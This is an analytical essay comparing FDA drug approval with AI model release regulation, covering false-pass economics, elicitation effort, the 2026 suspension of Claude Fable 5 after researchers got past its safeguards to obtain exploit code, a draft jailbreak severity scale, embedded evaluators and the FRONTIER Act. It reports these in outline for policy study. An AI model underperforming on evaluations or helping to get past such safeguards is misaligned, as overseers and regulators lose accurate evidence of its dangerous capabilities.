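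The European Code normally requires outside evaluators. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, however, a developer can claim an exemption if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by comparable benchmark results. This exemption raises the non-inferiority problem again, because an insensitive benchmark makes dangerous and safe models look alike and so would make the exemption easier to obtain.

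### The odds of a lucky pass

Even a sensitive test sometimes passes the wrong product by chance, and a company might gamble on that. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, worked out when the gamble pays for a company that knows its drug is useless. Let *C* be the cost of the trial, *R* the profit if the FDA approves the drug, and *α* the chance that a useless drug passes. On average the company gains αR − C, so it has no reason to run the trial if

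α ≤ C/R

If a trial costs $50 million and the profit is $1 billion, the limit is 5%. If the trial cost $1 million, the limit would be 0.1%.

Bates and colleagues give an example of a regulator exceeding the limit. In their example, a trial costs $10 million, passes 5% of useless drugs and detects 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, testing a useless drug loses $5 million on average, so companies don't run the trial. With approval worth $1 billion, testing a useless drug earns $40 million on average. In that case, 56% of the drugs that pass will be useless if there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one.

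Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derived the same ratio and estimated it at about 15% for an average Phase 3 trial. By that measure, the FDA's usual standards are much stricter than they need to be to deter gambling. Bates and colleagues were more concerned about cheap trials of very profitable drugs. The table applies the formula to the three standards they studied and to one trial at the usual 2.5% threshold, with a total cost of $50 million in each case.

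| Standard | Chance that a useless drug passes | Profit above which the gamble pays |
|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| Success in one trial at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Success in one trial at the usual threshold | 2.5% | $2 billion |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | About $1 billion |

The last standard is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but Bates and colleagues note that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. The third row is relevant to the FDA's 2026 move to a single pivotal trial. Some drugs earn far more than $2 billion, so the supporting evidence the agency asks for alongside the trial matters a good deal.

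The calculation leaves out other deterrents, such as lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers that refuse to pay much for a doubtful drug. A reviewer's objection to a similar argument about cancer drugs, printed in The Cancer Letter, was that companies almost never start Phase 3 without a Phase 2 trial. A useless drug would usually have to get lucky in Phase 2 as well. Companies also rarely know that a drug is useless. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) extends the argument to companies that have only a private opinion about their drug, and recommends a false-approval rate strictly below C/R.

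### Cheap evaluations

An AI developer that suspects its model is over the danger limit might test it anyway, hoping to pass by chance. Automated evaluations make this inexpensive. Suppose a test costs $1 million, release is worth $1 billion, and 2.5% of dangerous models pass by chance. A developer with a dangerous model would gain $24 million on average by taking the test. The money it spent on training wouldn't deter it, because that money is gone either way.

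A regulator could lower the chance of a false pass to 0.1%, but that would take many more tasks or a stricter limit. It could also require a deposit that the developer loses if the model fails. A deposit of about $25 million would cancel the expected gain from a 2.5% chance of a false pass. Honest developers would also lose money. If a safe model fails 12% of the time, its developer would lose about $3 million on average, which is small compared with the value of the release but could be serious for a start-up.

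Developers may also be tempted to repeat a test if it is cheap. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, consider a company that collects evidence in stages and can stop whenever it likes. They score the evidence with an e-process, which works like the winnings of a gambler at a fair table. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, whenever they choose to stop. Suppose a test costs $1 million, a release is worth $1 billion, and the regulator allows release only when the score for safety reaches 1,000. A developer with a dangerous model can then expect to make at most $1 million from the attempt, which only covers the cost of the test. This limit holds even if the developer checks the score after every task, but not if it can discard a bad run and start again for free.

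The number of tests a developer can choose from also matters. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that correcting for multiple tests is appropriate to the extent that adding tests doesn't change research costs. A developer can run 50 variants of an automated evaluation for little more than the cost of setting up one, so a full correction is justified if it is allowed to choose which result to submit.

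All of these rules account for chance, but they don't protect against weak elicitation. Bates and colleagues assume that the company takes no hidden action that affects the trial's outcome, but a developer's elicitation effort is such an action. A model that could complete 70% of the tasks, but completes only 50% when its developer tests it, will pass a limit of 60% nearly every time, whatever the protocol's stated false-pass rate. The regulator has to establish that the test is sensitive, for instance with a positive control, before a false-pass rate such as 0.1% is meaningful.

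### Benefits for some and harms for others

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and harms for the same group of patients, but a capable AI model may benefit one person and harm another. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) describes how Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to defenders. Anthropic made both decisions because Mythos could find software flaws.

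Most release tests measure only dangerous capabilities. It makes sense to require proof of benefit for medicines because neither patients nor their doctors can easily tell whether a drug worked. A programmer can usually tell within minutes whether a model's code runs, and can stop paying if it doesn't. Requiring a trial of benefit for uses like this would add cost and delay without protecting many people. A trial would be more useful for medical advice or tutoring, where results take longer to appear and users can't see how they would have done without the model.

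A regulator deciding whether to accept a known danger also needs to know the benefit. It could allow the release of models below every harm limit without proof of benefit. A developer that wanted to release a model above a limit, even to a restricted group, would have to show a benefit on an endpoint it had named beforehand.

Weighing that benefit against the harm would still be difficult. Suppose defenders use a model to prevent $2 billion of damage, while criminals use it to cause $500 million. The public gains $1.5 billion overall, but a small hospital without a security team may be among the victims and get none of the benefit. The FDA's method is little help here. The agency would surely hesitate over a drug that cured the people who took it but made some of their neighbours ill, even if it cured more people than it harmed.

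### The cost of delay

A regulator that counts only harms will tend to overlook the benefits lost by waiting. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett's remark about drug-style approval, begins with beta blockers, a class of heart medicines. By its account, the FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The paper cites expert estimates that such delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year.

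Regulators make this mistake for an understandable reason. When an approved drug kills people, the victims can be identified, and Congress asks who approved it. People who die because a good drug is late form an "invisible graveyard", and almost nobody blames the agency for their deaths. An official who wants to avoid criticism will therefore ask for another study.

Delaying AI could cause larger losses than delaying drugs. Developers often replace a model within 10 to 15 months, so a three-month review could take up a quarter of its useful life. Delaying a heart drug harms heart patients, but delaying a general-purpose model holds back medical research, diagnosis, software security and thousands of other activities at once. If each model helps to build the next, the delays add up. While defenders wait for better models, criminals can use foreign or downloadable ones that no American agency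 has reviewed.

Lyons shares Stein and Dunlop's worry that the cost of compliance favours large incumbents. He adds that Sam Altman's 2023 request to the Senate for licensing surprised economists less than other people. He also doubts that the public would learn much from approval. A drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, but a model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests, so a certificate could create a false sense of security. The beta-blocker essay adds that requiring permission for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment.

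The essay makes a serious case, but its comparison of drug and AI timelines is misleading. It compares the short life of a model with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug, a period that includes the laboratory work and all the trials, from discovery to registration. The government vetting in the June 2026 order takes up at most about 7% to 10% of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months.

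People can also keep using the previous model during a review, so the delay deprives them only of the new model's improvements. These may be small for a routine update and could be large for a model that can do something entirely new, but such a model is also the most likely to bring new dangers. Giving defenders early access would reduce the loss where it is greatest, and the essay calls this reasonable.

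Beta blockers are also a favourable example for the argument against caution, because we now know they work. A fair assessment of caution would include the useless and dangerous drugs that the FDA kept off the market or wishes it had, such as encainide and flecainide, approved heart drugs that proved deadly in CAST.

Lyons would rather rely on developers' own judgement and on lawsuits, and he notes that Anthropic restricted Mythos without any government order. That worked because Anthropic's tests revealed the danger and its managers acted on it. Another developer might test less thoroughly or decide differently. If a model's behaviour is too uncertain for a regulator to assess, it is also uncertain for the company. A lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late to protect the victims.

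Whether it is worth delaying release for a test depends heavily on how many dangerous models the test catches. Suppose a new model would bring $1 billion more benefit a month than its predecessor, testing takes a month, and there is a 2% chance that the model would cause $100 billion of damage. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models prevents $1.6 billion of damage on average, which is more than the delay costs. A test that catches 30% prevents only $600 million on average, so the public would be better off without it. Anyone who wants release to wait for a test therefore has to show that the test is sensitive enough to justify the delay.

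### Error rates that reflect both mistakes

Approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one both harm patients, but the usual 2.5% significance threshold isn't adjusted for how those harms differ between diseases. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses data on the burden of disease to find the threshold that minimises the expected harm from both mistakes. In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated a threshold of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment. Patients with so little to lose should accept a much higher risk that a drug is useless. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5% was too lenient.

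The same reasoning can set a release limit for AI. The table uses invented figures, in which 5% of new models are dangerous and blocking a safe one costs the public $2 billion. A strict limit passes 1% of dangerous models and blocks 30% of safe ones, while a loose limit passes 10% and blocks 5%.

| Damage from releasing a dangerous model | Average cost per model, strict limit | Average cost per model, loose limit |
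|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $580 million | $195 million |
| $200 billion | $670 million | $1,095 million |

The loose limit is better if the damage is below about $106 billion, and the strict one is better above that. A regulator could reasonably use a loose limit for fraud and a strict one for engineered pandemics.

Bates and colleagues object that Isakov and colleagues don't consider how companies would respond to a looser threshold. At a threshold of 27.9%, a company that can run a trial for $50 million would profit from testing a useless cancer drug if approval were worth more than about $180 million. More useless drugs would enter trials, and the threshold would no longer be the best one. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its regulator minimises a weighted total of both errors while accounting for how the threshold affects which companies run trials.

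Drug regulators can estimate most of the inputs to these calculations from death records and past trials. For AI, sales and productivity data could give a rough estimate of the cost of blocking a safe model. Nobody has comparable records of what share of models are dangerous, how much damage a dangerous model would do, or how often a test would miss one. Positive controls could provide an estimate of that miss rate fairly soon.

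## Who judges the result

Even when an evaluator has a sensitive test and knows how often it misses a dangerous model, somebody still has to choose the passing mark, run the test and act on the score. A developer that writes its own capability thresholds usually does all three itself.

In drug regulation, the sponsor proposes the endpoint and runs the trial, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. The sponsor, which has the most to gain from approval, produces nearly all the evidence, although people who want an FDA for AI sometimes picture the agency as a government laboratory that tests the product itself.

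The FDA's decision remains a judgement, and the agency can even approve a drug that missed its primary endpoint.

### Aducanumab

Biogen tested aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in two Phase 3 trials with the same design. The primary endpoint measured how fast patients' thinking and everyday abilities declined. In 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. It then repeated the analysis with later data included and found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but not the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers to review the results, and none of them voted to accept the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked.

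The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, on a different basis. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency judged that reducing amyloid was reasonably likely to benefit patients, which is the standard for accelerated approval. Nobody had asked the advisers whether a reduction in amyloid could stand in for slower decline, and three of them resigned. The FDA required another trial to confirm the benefit, but Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended that trial early.

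Biogen had fixed its endpoint in advance, as the rules require. After results on that endpoint were mixed, the FDA relied on a surrogate. The law allowed this, and patients had few other treatments. But a statistician would have been suspicious if a sponsor had switched outcomes at that stage, and the same reason for suspicion applies when the regulator does it.

### uniQure's gene therapy

The FDA can also change its mind about a trial's design. uniQure developed AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Surgeons deliver it into the brain in a single operation. According to uniQure (2026), its American study randomly assigned 16 patients to the therapy and 10 to a sham procedure, and four of those 10 received the therapy after about a year. That left at most six untreated patients for a longer comparison.

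uniQure therefore used an external control. It compared treated patients with similar people in Enroll-HD, a study that follows people with Huntington's without treating them. In September 2025 the company announced that the high dose had met its pre-specified primary endpoint, slower progression on a combined rating scale over 36 months, as uniQure's *Huntington’s Disease* recounts.

According to the company, the FDA said in November 2024 that such a comparison might serve as the main evidence for accelerated approval, and the company shared its protocols and analysis plans with the agency before running the analysis. After a meeting with the FDA in October 2025, uniQure (2025) announced on 3 November that it believed the agency "no longer agrees" that the data might be adequate. The company had relied on guidance from meetings, which is easier for the FDA to withdraw than a special protocol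 assessment, the agency's firmest commitment to a trial design.

Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that the FDA formally rejected the external control in the minutes of another meeting, held on 30 January 2026. The agency strongly recommended a new randomised trial against sham surgery. On 5 March a senior official, speaking anonymously to reporters, called AMT-130 a "failed product". Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial* reports that the official's main scientific objection was that patients in a trial may experience a placebo effect, whereas people in a registry don't.

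The objection is serious. Suppose untreated people lose three points on a rating scale over three years, and people who think they have had a promising brain operation lose only two because they try harder at the tests. A therapy that does nothing would then seem to slow the disease by a third. But it's less obvious that such an effect would last three years. A sham trial would also mean that some patients go under anaesthetic and have their scalps cut for no benefit, though the official said nobody would have to drill into their skulls, according to BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*.

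uniQure and the FDA also disagreed about what they had previously agreed to. AgencyIQ's *uniQure controversy, Prasad exit leave rare disease field wondering where FDA stands* cites press reports that an FDA official accused uniQure of lying about its earlier dealings with the agency.

The FDA reversed itself again. uniQure (2026) announced on 17 June that the agency would accept the three-year analysis as the primary basis of an application. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) links the reversal to the departures of Makary and Prasad, who had announced the one-trial policy in February. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the FDA accepted the application on 2 November and set a target decision date of 1 May 2027. The agency tentatively plans to consult outside advisers. uniQure is preparing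 a trial of about 200 people, a third of whom will receive standard care.

Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026) reports that, about five weeks before the FDA accepted uniQure's application, the therapy missed its primary endpoint at 48 months. The application rests on the 36-month result, and the miss made the evidence harder to interpret.

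The FDA considered the three-year analysis inadequate in January but good enough to submit in June. Pre-specification limited what uniQure could do with its data, but it didn't settle whether the FDA would accept the comparison. An AI developer that agreed on a release test with a regulator could face a similar reversal after a change of officials, unless the law made the agreement binding.

### Executive Order 14409

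President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), divides the work differently. It gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things.

First, the departments had to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides whether a model qualifies. The departments share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

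They also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides can choose together. That release is limited, so the public may get the model later still. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

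This is nearly the reverse of drug regulation. The government sets the threshold and can run the test, but the company decides whether to release the model. Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically affect release. It identifies a model the government would like to examine, and the order doesn't define what would count as failing the examination.

Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them. But a regulator can still publish the passing threshold, as school examiners do while keeping the questions secret. If it classifies both, outsiders can't tell whether it treats two companies alike or whether it changed the threshold after seeing a score.

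The framework's first months depended heavily on arrangements with individual companies. OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 after a reported White House request. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards after the government took its most forceful action so far against a released model. The government took that action ten days after Trump signed the order, using a power the order doesn't mention.

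### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

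At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent it. The letter used export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

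The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* collects press accounts of what else prompted the order. In one, senior officials told Anthropic that the NSA had verified the jailbreak. In another, the government suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to the model.

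Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company responded by giving the same problems to other models. Less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get, and that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt new releases.

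This is the control-arm argument, and it is good but limited. If an older public model can do the task, withdrawing Fable removes little danger from that task. But Anthropic chose and ran the comparison, and had a large commercial interest in the answer. The comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had reported. It couldn't show what a more determined attacker might have obtained by the same route, and didn't address the suspicion about China.

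On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless programming requests. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers one known technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch, so it provides little evidence about unreported techniques.

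Anthropic also published four commitments:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
- It will investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
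- It will help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Some of these continued earlier work, so it's hard to tell which the government insisted on. None includes a test result that would let a model stay on the market, or one that would justify taking it off.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic proposes using a common scale in the next dispute, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

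| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

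Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low for capability gain. The government might have disagreed, but both would at least have been arguing about the same question. The first criterion also has the moving-baseline problem, because the same dangerous help will score lower as public models improve.

How the drafters combine the scores will matter as much as the scores. Suppose they score each criterion from 1 to 5 and take the average. A jailbreak that offers nothing new, but is broad, easy and well known, would get 1, 5, 5 and 5, for an average of 4. One that helps experts attack a power grid, but is narrow, difficult and obscure, would get 5, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 2. The average ranks the first as more serious, even though it is a nuisance and the second could be a disaster. A better rule would treat any jailbreak with almost no capability gain as minor,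 and use the other criteria to decide how urgently to deal with the rest.

For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying protections as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A government would need a lower threshold for ordering a suspension, but the draft doesn't set one.

### Formal procedures and emergencies

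The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI. Even so, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that the government's handling of Fable 5 may have been worse than that. Nobody outside the talks knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. A process set by Congress would have required public reasons, a chance to appeal and limits on what officials could do. Londoño thinks it would also have made outcomes more predictable.

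The case for reasons and appeals is strong. When the FDA objected to uniQure's evidence, the company received minutes that identified the problem and the trial that would fix it. Anthropic received a letter without specifics and was told the evidence verbally, so it had to work out the objection before it could answer.

The claim about predictability is weaker. uniQure dealt with the FDA through formal meetings, and the agency still surprised it by reversing itself twice. Londoño also accuses the FDA of imposing extra reviews for political reasons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its procedures keep decisions technical. The formal route wasn't faster either. The Fable controls lasted 18 days, while more than seven months passed between uniQure announcing the FDA's objection and announcing that the agency had relented. A formal process makes it easier to find out what the regulator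 wants and to challenge it, but the regulator can still change its mind.

The best defence of the government is that some dangers require action before a procedure can be completed. Attackers can copy a working jailbreak within hours of learning it. If officials had evidence that a hostile group was using the model, a month of hearings would have been reckless. They also couldn't have applied the order's threshold on 12 June, because the departments had barely begun to develop it.

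But a government can act immediately and still state its grounds. Even when the FDA imposes an urgent clinical hold, it must choose a reason from a published list. An emergency rule for AI could work the same way. For example, officials might suspend a model for up to seven days if a government laboratory reproduces a jailbreak, and extend the suspension only if the jailbreak produces an attack that no public model can produce without a jailbreak. Comparing several models on the same tasks takes days at most. In the Fable case, that comparison would either have ended the suspension quickly or given the government a much better reason to continue it.

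Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that month that this power should follow a third-party assessment and cover only four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. Forecast International points out that the government might have claimed to meet much of this, since Amazon was a third party and cybersecurity was on the list.

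### Evaluators inside the companies

Amazon is an awkward third party because it also develops AI models. A rival has good reason to search hard for faults, which helps with weak elicitation, but equally good reason to exaggerate them. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Elon Musk nevertheless proposed in September that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared standards body at the time.

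Anthropic and OpenAI have since given independent organisations unusually close access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would get access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

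OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a great deal if the report concerns a model OpenAI is about to release.

These arrangements address the limited access that weakened earlier outside testing and make it harder for a company to describe its own tests selectively. But METR, unlike bank examiners, doesn't work for an authority that can punish the company it examines. If METR publishes a damning report, Anthropic decides what to do about it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. They also need measurement standards, a way to report failures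 and a duty on companies to fix them.

The White House has added auditors to this system. On 29 September 2026, companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

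Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they have the standards. This may do little harm if the auditors wait for the standards before judging anything. But auditors of internal controls check whether a company follows sound procedures, and a company can follow them carefully and still release a dangerous model. Because the commitments are voluntary, the accord gives the auditors no power to stop a release.

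### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI supports it. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August one of the sponsors was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

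The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would require two kinds of outside check. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

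The table compares these two with the evaluators already at work.

| | Access | Publication | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to an employee's | METR reports, with narrow redactions | None |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | They publish, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | None |
| Yearly auditor under the bill | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days | None |
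| Licensed verifier under the bill | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The government gets each report when the developer does, and the developer publishes a redacted copy | Must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours |

The verifier is the closest equivalent to an evaluator with a trial protocol. To get a licence, it must submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use, and the Commerce Department must find every part of the plan adequate. It can lose its licence if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough. A developer would still choose and pay its own verifier, so it might look for a lenient one, and the main protection against that is the risk that the verifier would lose its licence.

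The bill's standard also resembles the FDA's. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. It doesn't specify how a verifier should weigh faster medical research against a small chance of disaster.

A model that fails this standard may still go on sale. The verifier recommends corrections, the developer describes what it will do, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrections mandatory. But the Secretary can suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident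 count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", so the power to suspend would depend heavily on how the Secretary and the courts interpret the word.

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full finding. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with new findings. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supports the order.

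If this law had applied to Fable 5 and the Secretary had issued a provisional order on 12 June, Anthropic would immediately have received the preliminary reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. If it had applied for a hearing that day, it would have been entitled to a decision by 12 July. A separate request to lift the order would have required an answer by 26 June. Without a final order, the suspension would have ended by 27 July. Negotiations ended the actual suspension on 30 June, so the law might not have restored access any sooner. Anthropic could have asked a court to block the provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

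The Amazon finding probably would not have met the bill's definition. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, which is far short of $1 billion of damage. But its argument about other models might not have settled the matter. The bill excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so GPT-5.5's capabilities would not count under that exclusion. Anthropic would have had to argue that help from a rival's public model was already "publicly available" under another part of the definition.

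The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes these orders as the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would then be unable to use export controls in such cases, though they might still be able to use them if they cited a lesser threat to national security.

The bill therefore lets someone other than the developer stop a release on a stated criterion, but it defines that criterion as an amount of harm and doesn't specify which test result would show that a model meets it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a final order must include an assessment that applies them, though the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any.
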